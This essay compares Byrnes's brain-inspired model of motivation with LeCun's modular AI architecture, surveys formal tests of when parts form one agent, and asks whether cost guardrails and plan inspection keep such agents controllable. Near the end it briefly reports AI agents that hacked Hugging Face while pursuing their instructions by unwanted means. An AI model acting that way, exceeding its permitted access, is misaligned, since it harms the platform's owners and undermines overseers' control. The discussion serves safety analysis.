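Byrnes thinks a brain-like machine would need this duplication too, clumsy as it can look. His example is a mouse that flees from an expanding dark shape overhead, which often means a diving bird. A detector in the mouse's brainstem connects directly to a circuit for running away. The visual cortex may also learn to recognise the shape, but genes cannot connect the escape circuit to the right cortical neurons, because nobody can predict which neurons those will be. The cortex also might not have learned the pattern by the time the mouse first needs to flee, and a mouse that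 fails to run then may die.

The same obstacle affects every innate drive. Genes can tie a reward to sweetness on the tongue, but they can't tie one to whichever neurons come to represent a cake, a friend or a debt. Byrnes's model of motivation is largely an attempt to explain how the brain overcomes this obstacle.

### How a thought becomes an action

The cortex is roughly what Byrnes calls the Thought Generator. It combines the functions of LeCun's world model and his actor, since a thought can be a memory, a prediction or a plan to move.

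When someone thinks of going to the gym, trained predictors receive the resulting pattern of activity in the cortex. Byrnes calls these predictors Thought Assessors and places them mostly in the striatum. Each forecasts one signal that the Steering Subsystem can produce, such as salivation, goosebumps or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. There may be hundreds or thousands of these forecasts, which together form a scorecard for the thought.

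The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about pain, hunger and so on. It then triggers hormones and reflexes and sends back a signal called valence, which rates the current thought as good or bad, all things considered. If the valence is positive, the thought persists, can move the muscles and leads to further thoughts, such as where the gym shoes are. If it is negative, the cortex drops the thought and produces another, such as going to a café.

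The person therefore compares the gym and the café one after the other. Byrnes thinks two full plans cannot be active at once because they would need different patterns in the same neurons. LeCun's machine has a similar limit because it has only one world-model engine. Byrnes does allow for smaller contests between options while a thought is forming.

The Steering Subsystem also sends training signals. Some correct the Thought Assessors' forecasts, and valence trains the cortex to produce thoughts that will get higher valence. The cortex learns its model of the world mainly by predicting sensory input, as in LeCun's design.

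On its own, a Thought Assessor looks only a fraction of a second ahead. Byrnes extends its reach with a loop. If g(t) is the predictor's guess and r(t) is the signal that the Steering Subsystem returns, then

r(t) = a value from the innate circuits, when they have evidence of their own

r(t) = g(t), when they have none

and learning moves g(t) towards the value that r will have about 0.3 seconds later. The brain probably blends the two cases, but the simple version shows how the loop works. Imagine that someone feels cold and thinks of a sweater upstairs. Climbing the stairs is not pleasant in itself, and the innate circuits have no evidence yet that anything good is happening. They return the predictor's hopeful guess as valence, and the person keeps climbing. Once the sweater is on, its warmth and softness provide evidence, and the innate circuits override the guess with a value of their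 own.

The idea of getting the sweater is active in the cortex throughout the climb, so a predictor that links this idea with warmth can predict correctly from the first stair. The learning does not have to spread backward from the top of the stairs in steps of 0.3 seconds.

Unlike Sutton's value function, which estimates a long-run total, the guess in Byrnes's circuit estimates only the next override. He points out that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds does not seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20. He doubts that the difference between the two kinds of estimate matters much for his overall account. But if he is right about the circuit, human choices do not neatly follow the long-run total that Sutton and LeCun have in mind.

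### From a taste to a goal

Byrnes's main example is his own wish for another slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake. As he lifted his first forkful, his predictors expected something mildly pleasant. Then taste signals reached his medulla, and innate circuits there produced a much stronger reaction. With invented numbers, suppose the guess was 2 and the override was 8. If learning closes half the gap, the guess in similar circumstances rises to

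2 + 0.5 × (8 − 2) = 5

The predictor receives input from whatever neurons were active in the cortex at that moment, including those that represent eating prinsesstårta. From then on, activity in those neurons raises the predictor's guess even when there is no cake in the room. The brain has now attached value to the concept of eating the cake, although the medulla reacted only to its taste.

That value can then guide planning. Suppose an idle thought about the cake gets a valence of 1, wondering how to get some gets 2, and deciding to phone a bakery gets 3. Each step towards having cake raises valence, so the new thought tends to stay, while drifting back into a daydream lowers it. If the bakery is closed, the cortex can look for another way to get cake, even though no innate circuit contains a rule about bakeries.

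Byrnes admits he has no rigorous model of this stage. A reader objected that a vivid fantasy of eating the cake might activate the concept more strongly than the thought of a dull errand to get cash for the ingredients. Byrnes revised the post and now leaves open how the brain marks some thoughts as more real than others. He argues that the brain must do so somehow, since people can tell their fantasies from their plans, and that the predictors would learn to use the difference.

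His physical condition also affects whether he orders the cake. If he feels sick while phoning the bakery, one predictor forecasts that the call will lead to eating, and the Steering Subsystem lowers the thought's valence. It might fall from 3 to −1, and he would lose the urge to call, even though he will be well again when the cake arrives next week. He might then picture himself as a sensible person who plans ahead. This new thought has its own scorecard, and if its valence is positive, he orders the cake after all. Innate circuits therefore do part of the job that LeCun's machine would leave to the configurator, which would have to change the weight on a drive to suit the circumstances.

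### Rewards for things the reward system cannot represent

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher who has written in support of Byrnes's theory, gives a harder case in an essay for *Asterisk* magazine. He imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires and feeling ashamed. The bad feeling comes largely from the Steering Subsystem, which has no representation of scientists or admiration.

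The scorecard can explain how innate reactions come to depend on learned concepts. A Thought Assessor for some innate reaction starts with inputs from many cortical neurons, and training strengthens the ones that help it forecast the reaction. After years of social life, the useful inputs may include neurons that represent professional reputation. The Steering Subsystem receives a forecast of one of its own reactions, on a connection whose meaning was fixed before the person learned any concepts, so it never needs to decode those neurons.

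Byrnes suggests that laughter works similarly, with circuits in the hypothalamus triggering it when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is otherwise safe. Tickling meets these conditions in a baby, and a joke can meet them in an adult whose predictors have learned subtler kinds of threat and safety. An adult can even lie alone in bed and enjoy laughing at a funny thought. The reward then depends on the person's own thoughts, whereas Sutton places reward beyond the agent's direct control.

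This explanation requires an innate reaction with a trigger that the Steering Subsystem can detect. The trigger is obvious for sugar but unknown for most social feelings, and Byrnes says it is unknown for his own occasional wish to do a silly dance in front of a mirror. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks testing it properly may take very large brain-mapping projects.

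### The same learner with a different reward

Human and squirrel cortexes seem to use broadly similar learning algorithms, yet people learn to seek status and squirrels learn to bury nuts. Byrnes attributes most of the difference to their Steering Subsystems. He compares this to a program that can become good at either chess or Go, depending on its reward and data. He says that MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero, and would never adopt a goal such as fighting for justice.

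Jeff Hawkins, a brain theorist who also divides the brain into a learner and an innate part, has argued that an AI modelled on the cortex need not be dangerous, because the cortex has no goals of its own. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex alone. A useful machine also needs something to steer it, and the machine's goals will depend on that part. Someone could make the same mistake with any modular agent by inspecting its world model, finding no goals there and concluding that the whole agent has none.

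Byrnes sorts the possible contents of a Steering Subsystem into three categories. Category A contains whatever a learner needs to become generally intelligent. He expects this to include curiosity, at least early on. Later, a machine that wants to invent a better solar cell would seek information because it had learned that doing so helps. Curiosity alone might lead a learner to study the shapes of clouds forever, so he suspects it would also need a drive to attend to people, language or technology.

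Category B covers the other innate drives that people have, such as hunger, disgust, fear of spiders, and the social instincts behind love, guilt and a sense of fairness. Category C covers drives that no human has, such as a drive to increase a bank balance. Byrnes expects programmers to write Category C rewards because they are the obvious way to get a particular job done.

His most consequential claim is that social instincts belong in Category B, which means a machine could be highly intelligent without them. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can understand science and other people and carry out elaborate plans but have little concern for others. Autistic people, people with schizophrenia and a much-studied patient with no amygdala also have general intelligence, though their social drives differ from the norm in various ways.

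These cases are good evidence that intelligence does not require any particular set of social instincts, such as ordinary sympathy. They cannot show that a learner could do without social instincts altogether, because none of these people lacks them entirely. Byrnes observes that sociopaths would rather manipulate people than toys. The drive to attend to faces and speech, which he puts in Category A, is arguably a simple social instinct too. But a machine could have that interest in people without caring what happens to them, which is all his argument about motives requires.

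### One agent, many drives

Byrnes compares the two subsystems to gears in one machine and warns against treating them as rival agents. The Learning Subsystem cannot hold on to a thought unless the Steering Subsystem gives it enough valence, and the Steering Subsystem does not understand the world or make explicit plans. For example, a person might think of having surgery to alter their own Steering Subsystem, and that subsystem might respond with positive valence. In his view, both subsystems would have contributed to the decision, so the Learning Subsystem would not have outwitted the Steering Subsystem.

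Byrnes also traces both the wish to eat and the wish for freedom in someone on hunger strike to innate drives, rather than assigning the wish for freedom to reason. Social drives such as pride support the strike and compete with hunger, and the person either keeps fasting or eats. Pride has an advantage because it can attach to thoughts about what sort of person one is, which people need to make long-term commitments.

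In Byrnes's account, a person evaluates thoughts on a common scale and usually pursues one full plan at a time. Coherence over time is less certain, because valence depends on how a person is thinking about something. The same golfer may look forward to a game when thinking of friends and dread it when thinking of the score. Byrnes also distinguishes the brain's main reward system, which concerns success in life generally, from several narrower ones that train particular skills. Songbirds, for example, appear to have a separate reward for singing well. Such a reward need not make the bird several agents, since its improved song can still serve a larger goal such as attracting a mate.

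### Many cost functions, ten years earlier

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, had already proposed that different parts of the brain learn from different signals. The first of their three hypotheses is that the brain optimises cost functions, meaning that neurons change to get better at the role the cost defines. The second is that these costs differ between brain areas and change as a person grows up. The third is that learning happens within specialised structures suited to particular problems, such as short-term memory or routing information.

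Marblestone and colleagues' second hypothesis, that cost functions differ across brain areas and change over development, is the closest to Byrnes's theory. One area might reduce errors in movement, another might reduce surprise at what the eyes see, and a third might generate the cost that trains another area. They argued that nothing in a generic learning algorithm would make it learn what a human needs to know in the right order. Evolution could solve this with a sequence of costs. A face area might first learn to detect two dots above a line, and later learn to tell expressions apart with help from areas that process social reward. Similarly, a duckling learns what its parent looks like, then uses that image as a target while learning other skills, such as foraging.

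Marblestone's essay cites a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that describes a longer sequence of this kind. An infant starts with an innate detector for events in which one thing makes another move. Whatever caused the movement is probably a hand, so the detector can label examples from which the infant learns to recognise hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so an infant who can find both hands and eyes can begin to learn where others are looking.

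Byrnes explains more clearly where such signals come from and how they affect choices. Marblestone and colleagues allowed both genes and learning to shape the modules that compute cost functions. Byrnes traces all motivation back to the Steering Subsystem, and in his model the many forecasts contribute to a single valence signal. A brain area can be trained on its own cost function without setting a goal for the animal. For example, a visual area that learns to predict its next input does not make the animal seek predictable surroundings unless its prediction error also affects which actions the animal takes.

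### Byrnes and LeCun side by side

Marblestone notes that Byrnes's view of the brain overlaps substantially with LeCun's proposal. Their parts match roughly as follows.

| Function | LeCun | Byrnes | Location according to Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the world | World model | Thought Generator | Roughly the cortex |
| Proposing actions | Actor | Thought Generator | Roughly the cortex |
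| Innate evaluation | Intrinsic cost | Steering Subsystem | Hypothalamus and brainstem |
| Forecasting that evaluation | Critic | Thought Assessors | Mostly the striatum and parts of the amygdala |
| Adjusting drives to circumstances | Configurator | Part of the Steering Subsystem's work | Hypothalamus and brainstem |

LeCun and Byrnes disagree about the amygdala. LeCun compares it to his intrinsic cost, the module that must never learn. Byrnes thinks that it learns from scratch and that parts of it predict reactions such as freezing or releasing cortisol, which would make it part of LeCun's critic. In his view, when a child comes to fear dogs after a bite, the amygdala has learned a new prediction, while the innate response to pain lies elsewhere. If Byrnes is right, an engineered module based on the amygdala would have to be able to learn.

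The scorecard also fills a gap in LeCun's design. His intrinsic cost is a fixed function, but it has to score states represented in a form that a network learns. A fixed rule for human pain is much harder to write than one for a battery gauge, because the designer does not know in advance how the network will represent pain. Byrnes's fixed circuits take input from their own senses and from a set of forecasts with predetermined meanings. That would let a fixed evaluator influence learned goals, but it leaves open which reactions a designer should build in, and Byrnes's safety objection to LeCun is based on this open question.

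### Does the cortex start with nothing learned?

Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker to reject his claim that the cortex starts out useless and learns from scratch. They hold that natural selection equipped the mind with specialised modules for problems our ancestors faced. He also expects disagreement from Joshua Tenenbaum, who models thought as a kind of probabilistic reasoning. Other opponents he names compare the newborn cortex to a network pretrained by evolution.

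A reader with a background in neuroscience made a good case for this side in the comments on Byrnes's post. Animals have seen edges for as long as they have had eyes, so an animal that already had edge detectors would save time. Experiments seem to support this. When researchers keep an animal's eyelids closed so that it has never seen anything, neurons in its visual cortex still respond to lines at particular angles, and the cortex still contains an orderly map of the retina.

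Byrnes replied that evolution can provide a head start without storing any knowledge in the cortex. A convolutional network, for example, is structured to detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, but it begins with random weights and has to learn which patterns matter. He also asked whether the animals had experienced retinal waves, bursts of activity that cross the retina before the eyes open. The reader answered that blocking these waves disrupts the visual cortex about as badly as being born without eyes.

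That answer supports Byrnes's account, because it suggests that the cortex learns from the waves. But it also makes the dispute less clear-cut. If genes cause the retina to produce training data before birth, and the cortex reliably learns the same things from it, the animal's knowledge is learned in one sense and innate in another. Byrnes acknowledges that learning can begin in the womb.

Byrnes also argues that different areas of the cortex look broadly alike but end up doing very different jobs, which makes sense if they run similar learning algorithms on different inputs. He adds that some brain regions seem to mix their inputs at random on a small scale. If so, later stages could do nothing useful until they had learned to interpret the mixture. The reader doubted that this applies to the cortex, where connections between layers are fairly specific. O'Reilly, whom Byrnes names as an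 ally, holds that human cognitive functions emerge over years of learning from experience in the neocortex (*Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, 2026). This fits Byrnes's claim, but years of learning could also build on an innate start.

Evidence from newborn babies could help test Byrnes's account, but it is hard to interpret. Some researchers think that the brainstem controls nearly everything newborns do, as Byrnes would predict. However, a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn, and even simple observations can mislead. Newborns stick out their tongues when they see adults do it, which popular books have called imitation, but they do the same in response to flashing lights and bursts of music.

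Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from how well the hypothesis has helped him explain other facts about the mind. This is a reasonable motive for pursuing the hypothesis, though he is both proposing the explanations and judging them. The strict version, in which the cortex contributes nothing useful until it learns, seems less certain than the broader claim that experience supplies most of the cortex's content.

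Byrnes's account of unified motivation could survive even if the strict version is false. An innate circuit for recognising faces would give the cortex some knowledge from birth, but it could still be subject to the same valence signal as everything else. Innate cortical modules with their own drives would be a more serious challenge if they could control behaviour without going through valence. The brain would then have several sources of goals, and its unity would depend on how it resolved conflicts between them.

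## Formal tests of whether many parts make one agent

LeCun's architecture adds its drives into one cost function, and in Byrnes's account every thought gets one valence. These features make it seem natural to call either system a single agent, though so far that judgement is based only on a diagram. Several researchers have tried to replace such judgements with exact tests, which do not always give the same result.

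### Adapting to a changed world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, since it would not grow to fit a wider one.

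Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The causal graph is

choice → position → cheese

where each arrow means that one thing directly affects the next. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are

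going right = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

going left = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

so it goes right. Suppose an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and gives the mouse time to learn this. The two chances trade places, and the mouse should start going left. It should also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four. A mouse that adapts in these experiments passes the test.

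Another experiment separates the mouse's goal from its means. The experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants cheese then stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. The algorithm in *Discovering Agents* uses experiments like these to identify which choices respond to which goals, and assigns linked choices and goals to the same agent.

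The result can depend on whether the test includes the process that made the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat fails the test. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process pass together. Similarly, a policy that stops learning after training generally fails, while the training process passes. LeCun's machine could pass while running, because its planner would choose new routes once its world model had learned that a lift was closed, but a frozen Mode-1 habit would fail because it would not adapt.

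### An actor and its critic

Kenton and colleagues also apply their test to an actor and a critic that make a single decision. The critic predicts each action's reward, and the actor takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, Y = Q(A). The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction Y matches the actual reward R.

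Suppose the hospital robot works this way, and earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 if it arrives on time and 0.1 if it is late. It arrives on time in 80% of trips through the lobby and 60% of trips through the corridor. An accurate critic predicts

lobby = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

corridor = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

and the actor takes the lobby. Then building work cuts the lobby's figure to 30%. The critic learns this and lowers its prediction to 0.34, and the actor switches to the corridor. But if an experimenter holds the critic's predictions at their old values, the actor goes on choosing the lobby whatever the builders do. It responds to the critic and not directly to the building. The algorithm therefore finds two agents with separate goals, and neither goal is the reward itself.

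Kenton and colleagues also draw a coarser graph that leaves out the critic. Its one agent chooses actions to maximise reward, and they consider this an accurate but less detailed description of the same system. The choice of graph affects which incentives the system appears to have. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had pointed out that a reasonable-looking diagram with the critic as the only agent would imply that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings or its reward, even though in practice it clearly tries to influence both.

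In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) proved that the coarse description is legitimate, which *Discovering Agents* had left unexplained. They accept a simpler model of a system only if it stays accurate under the interventions it is meant to cover. Here, those interventions change how actions lead to outcomes or how outcomes lead to rewards. After every such change, the actor and critic together choose the same action as a single agent that maximises reward.

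So a system can have a goal that none of its modules has. This is the clearest formal result against inferring a system's goals from those of its modules, although it covers only one decision and assumes that the critic's predictions are exactly right. For example, the robot will not act like a reward maximiser until its critic has learned about the building work.

### Sharing a goal without acting as one

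Twenty robots with a common goal could still jam a lift. Jørgensen and colleagues give a precise example of this kind of coordination failure. In a hospital version of their example, two robots must carry a bed together. Each receives a reward of 2 if they meet at the west lift, 1 if they meet at the east lift and 0 if they go to different lifts. Once both are heading east, neither gains by changing direction alone, so they may settle for 1. A single agent controlling both robots would always send them west.

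The pair therefore has a stable outcome that no single reward maximiser would choose, and the one-agent model fails. The model works again if each robot assumes the other will respond to its choice. Each then goes west because it expects the other to follow.

Kenton and colleagues' algorithm gives the opposite answer in such cases. When they applied it to a person and a robot with the same utility, it merged the two into one agent. They regard this as a mistake and attribute it to an assumption that doesn't hold in this case. For a modular machine, the stricter answer, which counts the parts as separate agents, is more useful because it shows when they can end up with a poor joint action. LeCun's actor avoids this problem within a plan by choosing the whole sequence of actions together, and optimising the planning levels jointly would avoid it between levels.

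### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score instead of the yes-or-no answer that both of these tests give. The score is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. Called maximum entropy goal-directedness, it measures how much better a supposed goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing would.

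A goal alone does not say how competently a system pursues it. For each level of success, the method therefore takes the most random behaviour that would achieve that level, and then uses whichever level fits best. Consider a mouse that can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. Using natural logarithms, its score is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

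A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores the same, because the cheese's position predicts its behaviour just as well. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

MacDermott and colleagues' score can be used to compare a whole agent with its parts, though they do not discuss this use. Suppose the hospital robot always chooses the plan with the lower total cost, and that plan is also the less late one in 80% of its choices. Total cost then predicts every choice and scores 0.69 per choice. Lateness alone scores 0.19, counting only which plan is later and not by how much. The robot would therefore be better described as pursuing a lower total cost than as following its drive to reduce lateness.

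The score can also make part of an agent look like a bounded service. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect a distant target only through an intermediate result, the system scores at least as high for that result as for the target. For example, if the robot's wheel movements affect the delivery only by bringing the robot to the lift, they score at least as high for reaching the lift as for completing the delivery. Someone who measured only arrivals at the lift would find a narrow task that ends in two minutes and miss the larger plan.

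The score also depends on what the observer chooses to measure. A system scores zero for anything it cannot affect. If the supposed goal is the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, so a lift that goes up whenever someone presses a button counts as perfectly directed at going up. A low score may only mean that the observer left out the right goal. The score also covers only the situations the system encounters, so it can fail to distinguish a real goal from another that happened to coincide with it in those situations.

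A robot that is trying to reach the ward can also score lower because a mistaken map sends it down a blocked corridor. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by judging an agent's behaviour against its internal beliefs as well as the facts.

### Vetoes and weighted sums

Some people argue for treating capable systems as utility maximisers on the grounds that a system with inconsistent preferences will waste resources. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth replied that a system can avoid cycling through the same options without having a utility function. Its preferences may have gaps, where it keeps whichever of two options it already has. He showed that a committee in which every member has a veto can represent any such preferences, provided that they contain no cycles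 and the number of options is finite.

In this example, the hospital robot has two drives, punctuality and battery care, and three possible work schedules. Higher scores are better, and the last three columns give the weighted sums of the two drives' scores under different weights.

| Schedule | Punctuality | Battery care | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
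| X | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Y | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Z | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

With vetoes, the robot moves from X to Z because both scores rise. It never moves from X to Y, which would lower the battery score from 5 to 2, or from Y to X, which would lower punctuality. It also never moves between Y and Z. A robot that starts with X can therefore end up with Z, but one that starts with Y always keeps Y.

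A weighted sum removes this dependence on the starting point. It always ranks Z above X, and the weights determine where Y ranks. Y ties with X when punctuality has a weight of one half, and with Z when it has a weight of two thirds. Any other weights rank all three schedules without ties. LeCun's cost module is a sum of this kind, so no drive has a veto.

No utility function can describe the committee's preferences. The committee has no preference between X and Y or between Y and Z, so a utility function would have to assign all three schedules the same value. But the committee prefers Z to X, so the function would also have to assign Z a higher value than X.

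Wentworth suggested that human behaviour resembles the choices of such a committee, and that this supports the idea of negotiating subagents in the mind. The mathematics supports this idea only weakly, because it shows that a committee can represent the preferences, not that the system contains one. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) represents an agent by the probabilities it assigns to outcomes, and proves that one agent can be split into any number of distinct subagents whose combined probabilities match the original agent's. We can therefore infer little about how many parts a machine has from the number of subagents used to describe it.

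Wentworth later gave up part of his argument after Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, persuaded him that members of a committee would do better by trading away their vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, set out the reasoning with pizza toppings, but it works for the schedules as well. Suppose the robot seldom has the chance to move directly from X to Z. The battery drive could agree to allow moves from X to Y if the punctuality drive allowed moves from Y to Z:

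punctuality: 2 → 5 → 3, a gain of 1

battery care: 5 → 2 → 6, a gain of 1

Under the agreement, each drive loses on one kind of move but gains overall. If chances to move from Y to Z were much more common than chances to make the other move, punctuality would lose on average. The agreement would then be partly random, with probabilities that balance the two kinds of move. Wentworth and Lorell argue that committees have a reason to keep making such deals until they behave like a single utility maximiser.

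Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and list several weak points. Members with different beliefs about future offers may find no deal that suits them both. The members also ignore the future when they trade, but plan for it when they make the agreement. Modular machines add another difficulty because their drives are just numbers and cannot negotiate. A designer, or a training process that rewards better results, would have to complete the preferences for them. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this, and it is a realistic way for a veto system to turn into a weighted sum.

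### Weights that change during the day

A weighted sum gives a stable ranking only while the weights stay the same, and LeCun's configurator can change them. In the comments on Ivan Vendrov's summary of LeCun's design, *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (2022), one reader called the machine a utility maximiser. Another objected that the configurator keeps changing the cost function, so someone could offer the machine a series of trades that it would accept one by one but that would together leave it worse off.

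To see how this could happen, suppose the robot weights punctuality at 0.7 and battery care at 0.3 in the morning, and reverses the weights in the evening. The scores for each half-day are

morning: X = 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9, Y = 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1

evening: X = 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.1, Y = 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9

The robot starts with schedule X and loses 1 point each time it changes schedule. In the morning it switches to Y, because Y is worth 4.1 − 1 = 3.1 after the lost point and X is worth only 2.9. In the evening it switches back for the same reason. It ends the day with X again, having lost 2 points, and it will do the same tomorrow.

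A commenter replied that the robot still calculates expected value whenever it acts, even if it picks among several utility functions, and thought that this alone would be enough to make it seek power. The reply is right about the robot's unity at any given moment, when it has one evaluation and one place where it selects actions. But the objection is about the robot's coherence over time, which the commenter did not defend.

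Changing weights can still be coherent. In Wentworth's example, someone prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if the description of each state includes the route. Similarly, a robot that wants to charge only when its battery is low has a stable preference if the battery level is part of the state.

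If each half-day is scored with the weights in force at the time, keeping X all day gives 2.9 + 4.1 = 7, while switching twice gives 4.1 + 4.1 = 8.2 minus two fees. Switching is therefore worthwhile if each fee is below 0.6, because the robot gains more of what it values than it loses in fees. But a robot that considers only the current half-day will switch at any fee below 1.2. If the fee is between 0.6 and 1.2, it wastes points, which it could avoid by taking the evening's weights into account in the morning. A configurator that changes the weights without giving the planner information about future changes would make this kind of waste likely.

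### The objective or the level of description

The comparison of vetoes with weighted sums and the test for changing weights both define unity as a property of the system's objective. By this standard, a system is one agent if it has a single ranking of its options and that ranking lasts, regardless of how many modules it has.

The results of the other tests also depend on the level of description. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with the blueprint for a thermometer. If a graph includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the algorithm identifies the blueprint as the decision and accuracy as the goal. Without the blueprint, it identifies the thermometer as the decision. If the graph leaves out accuracy instead, the goal becomes producing a certain kind of thermometer. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*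 that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any result shows only how well a formal model fits a system. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as unfinished work.

Some descriptions are still better than others. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each voted on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tested whether a model of each country as a single agent could predict the new pollution levels.

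When countries chose the level with the highest total utility for their citizens, the model's error was 95% lower than a no-change forecast's. With median voting, it was 88.6% lower. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the model did 9.3% worse than the no-change forecast. The first result is unsurprising because the sum of these citizens' utilities has the same mathematical form as one citizen's utility. The median voting result is more informative because nothing guaranteed that a country would behave like one agent under that rule. A configurator that gave control to a random drive would resemble the random-citizen case, but one that followed a regular rule should be easier to predict.

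Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that if no part would change its rule in response to anything else, the whole cannot be an agent that adapts, provided that the coarse description keeps all the information the parts act on. This gives some formal support to Drexler's preference for collections of services that are fixed functions. The proof does not cover a machine whose critic keeps learning or whose planner uses an updated world model.

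To predict how a modular machine will affect its surroundings, we should use a description that includes them. The hospital robot's critic may have accurate prediction as its only goal, but the robot's movements affect patients and staff.

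## Whether the module boundaries make such an agent safe

LeCun accepts that his machine would be an agent but thinks it would still be controllable, because a separate cost module gives engineers a place to specify what the machine must avoid. The AI researcher Ivan Vendrov adds that a separate world model would let people inspect the machine's plans. Byrnes doubts that either boundary is enough, and others would leave out the modules that supply goals.

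### Guardrails inside the objective

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI systems something like a mother's instincts. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", in which a system can act only to complete the goals people give it, within built-in guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists LeCun's examples of guardrails. They include broad ones, such as empathy and subservience to humans, and simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

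A guardrail in this sense is a term in the cost. In slides for a talk, LeCun (2023) defined guardrail objectives as immutable terms that ensure safety. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, the slides for an April lecture at Brown University, kept the same arrangement. A task cost T scores only the final predicted state, while a guardrail cost G scores every predicted state along the way:

total = T(s[n]) + G(s[1]) + G(s[2]) + … + G(s[n])

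If the hospital robot knocked over a visitor in the lobby but still reached the ward on time, the final state might look perfect. Only the guardrail cost at the moment of the collision would count against the plan. LeCun also puts guardrails at both levels of a hierarchical plan, so safety still constrains the lower level, whose own task is to reach the lift.

A planning agent has an advantage over one that relies on trained habits because it can reject an action that nobody trained it to avoid, if its world model predicts the harm and its guardrail detects it. In LeCun's view, agents that use language models go straight from a situation to an action and cannot predict the effects.

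The slides don't specify how strict a guardrail is. LeCun writes that the machine pursues its task "subject to safety guardrails", which suggests a limit that no plan may cross, but his diagrams show guardrails as costs that the planner minimises along with the task cost. Suppose the robot is carrying blood for an operation. The slow route has a lateness cost of 60. The fast route has none, but it passes close to patients at speed, which adds a guardrail cost of 50. A planner that minimises the total cost would choose the fast route, whereas one with a strict limit would choose the slow route. Yet every route through a busy ward carries some risk of a collision, so a robot allowed no risk could not deliver the blood, and somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The configurator must also be unable to change the weight on a guardrail.

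In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun blamed "leaky" test environments and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). On 12 October, he said in Seoul that better system architecture and safety engineering could control such risks (Chinese financial news site 金融界, 2026, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*).

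LeCun's remark about the agents is less reassuring than he intended. The agents followed their instructions by means that nobody wanted, which is what people who worry about instrumental convergence expect. The incident is also poor evidence about LeCun's own design, because those agents were built on language models. In his April slides, he describes the complete architecture as a long-term vision, so any argument for its safety is still about a design.

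Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a talk in which LeCun called such systems safe by construction and compared the risk to that of air travel. The comparison suits the kitchen-knife rule, since engineers can define a safe distance and test for it, but it suits empathy much less well. Unlike a wing, a planner also searches for the plan with the lowest cost, and that search may find gaps in its safety tests.

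### Inspecting the plan

Vendrov argued in *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* that explicit planning would make an agent much easier to understand. If people can decode the states that the world model predicts, they can check a plan before the machine acts and reject it if any of those states is catastrophic. They can also see that the machine chose the plan because it predicted a low-cost outcome. A policy network that turns observations directly into actions doesn't provide this explanation.

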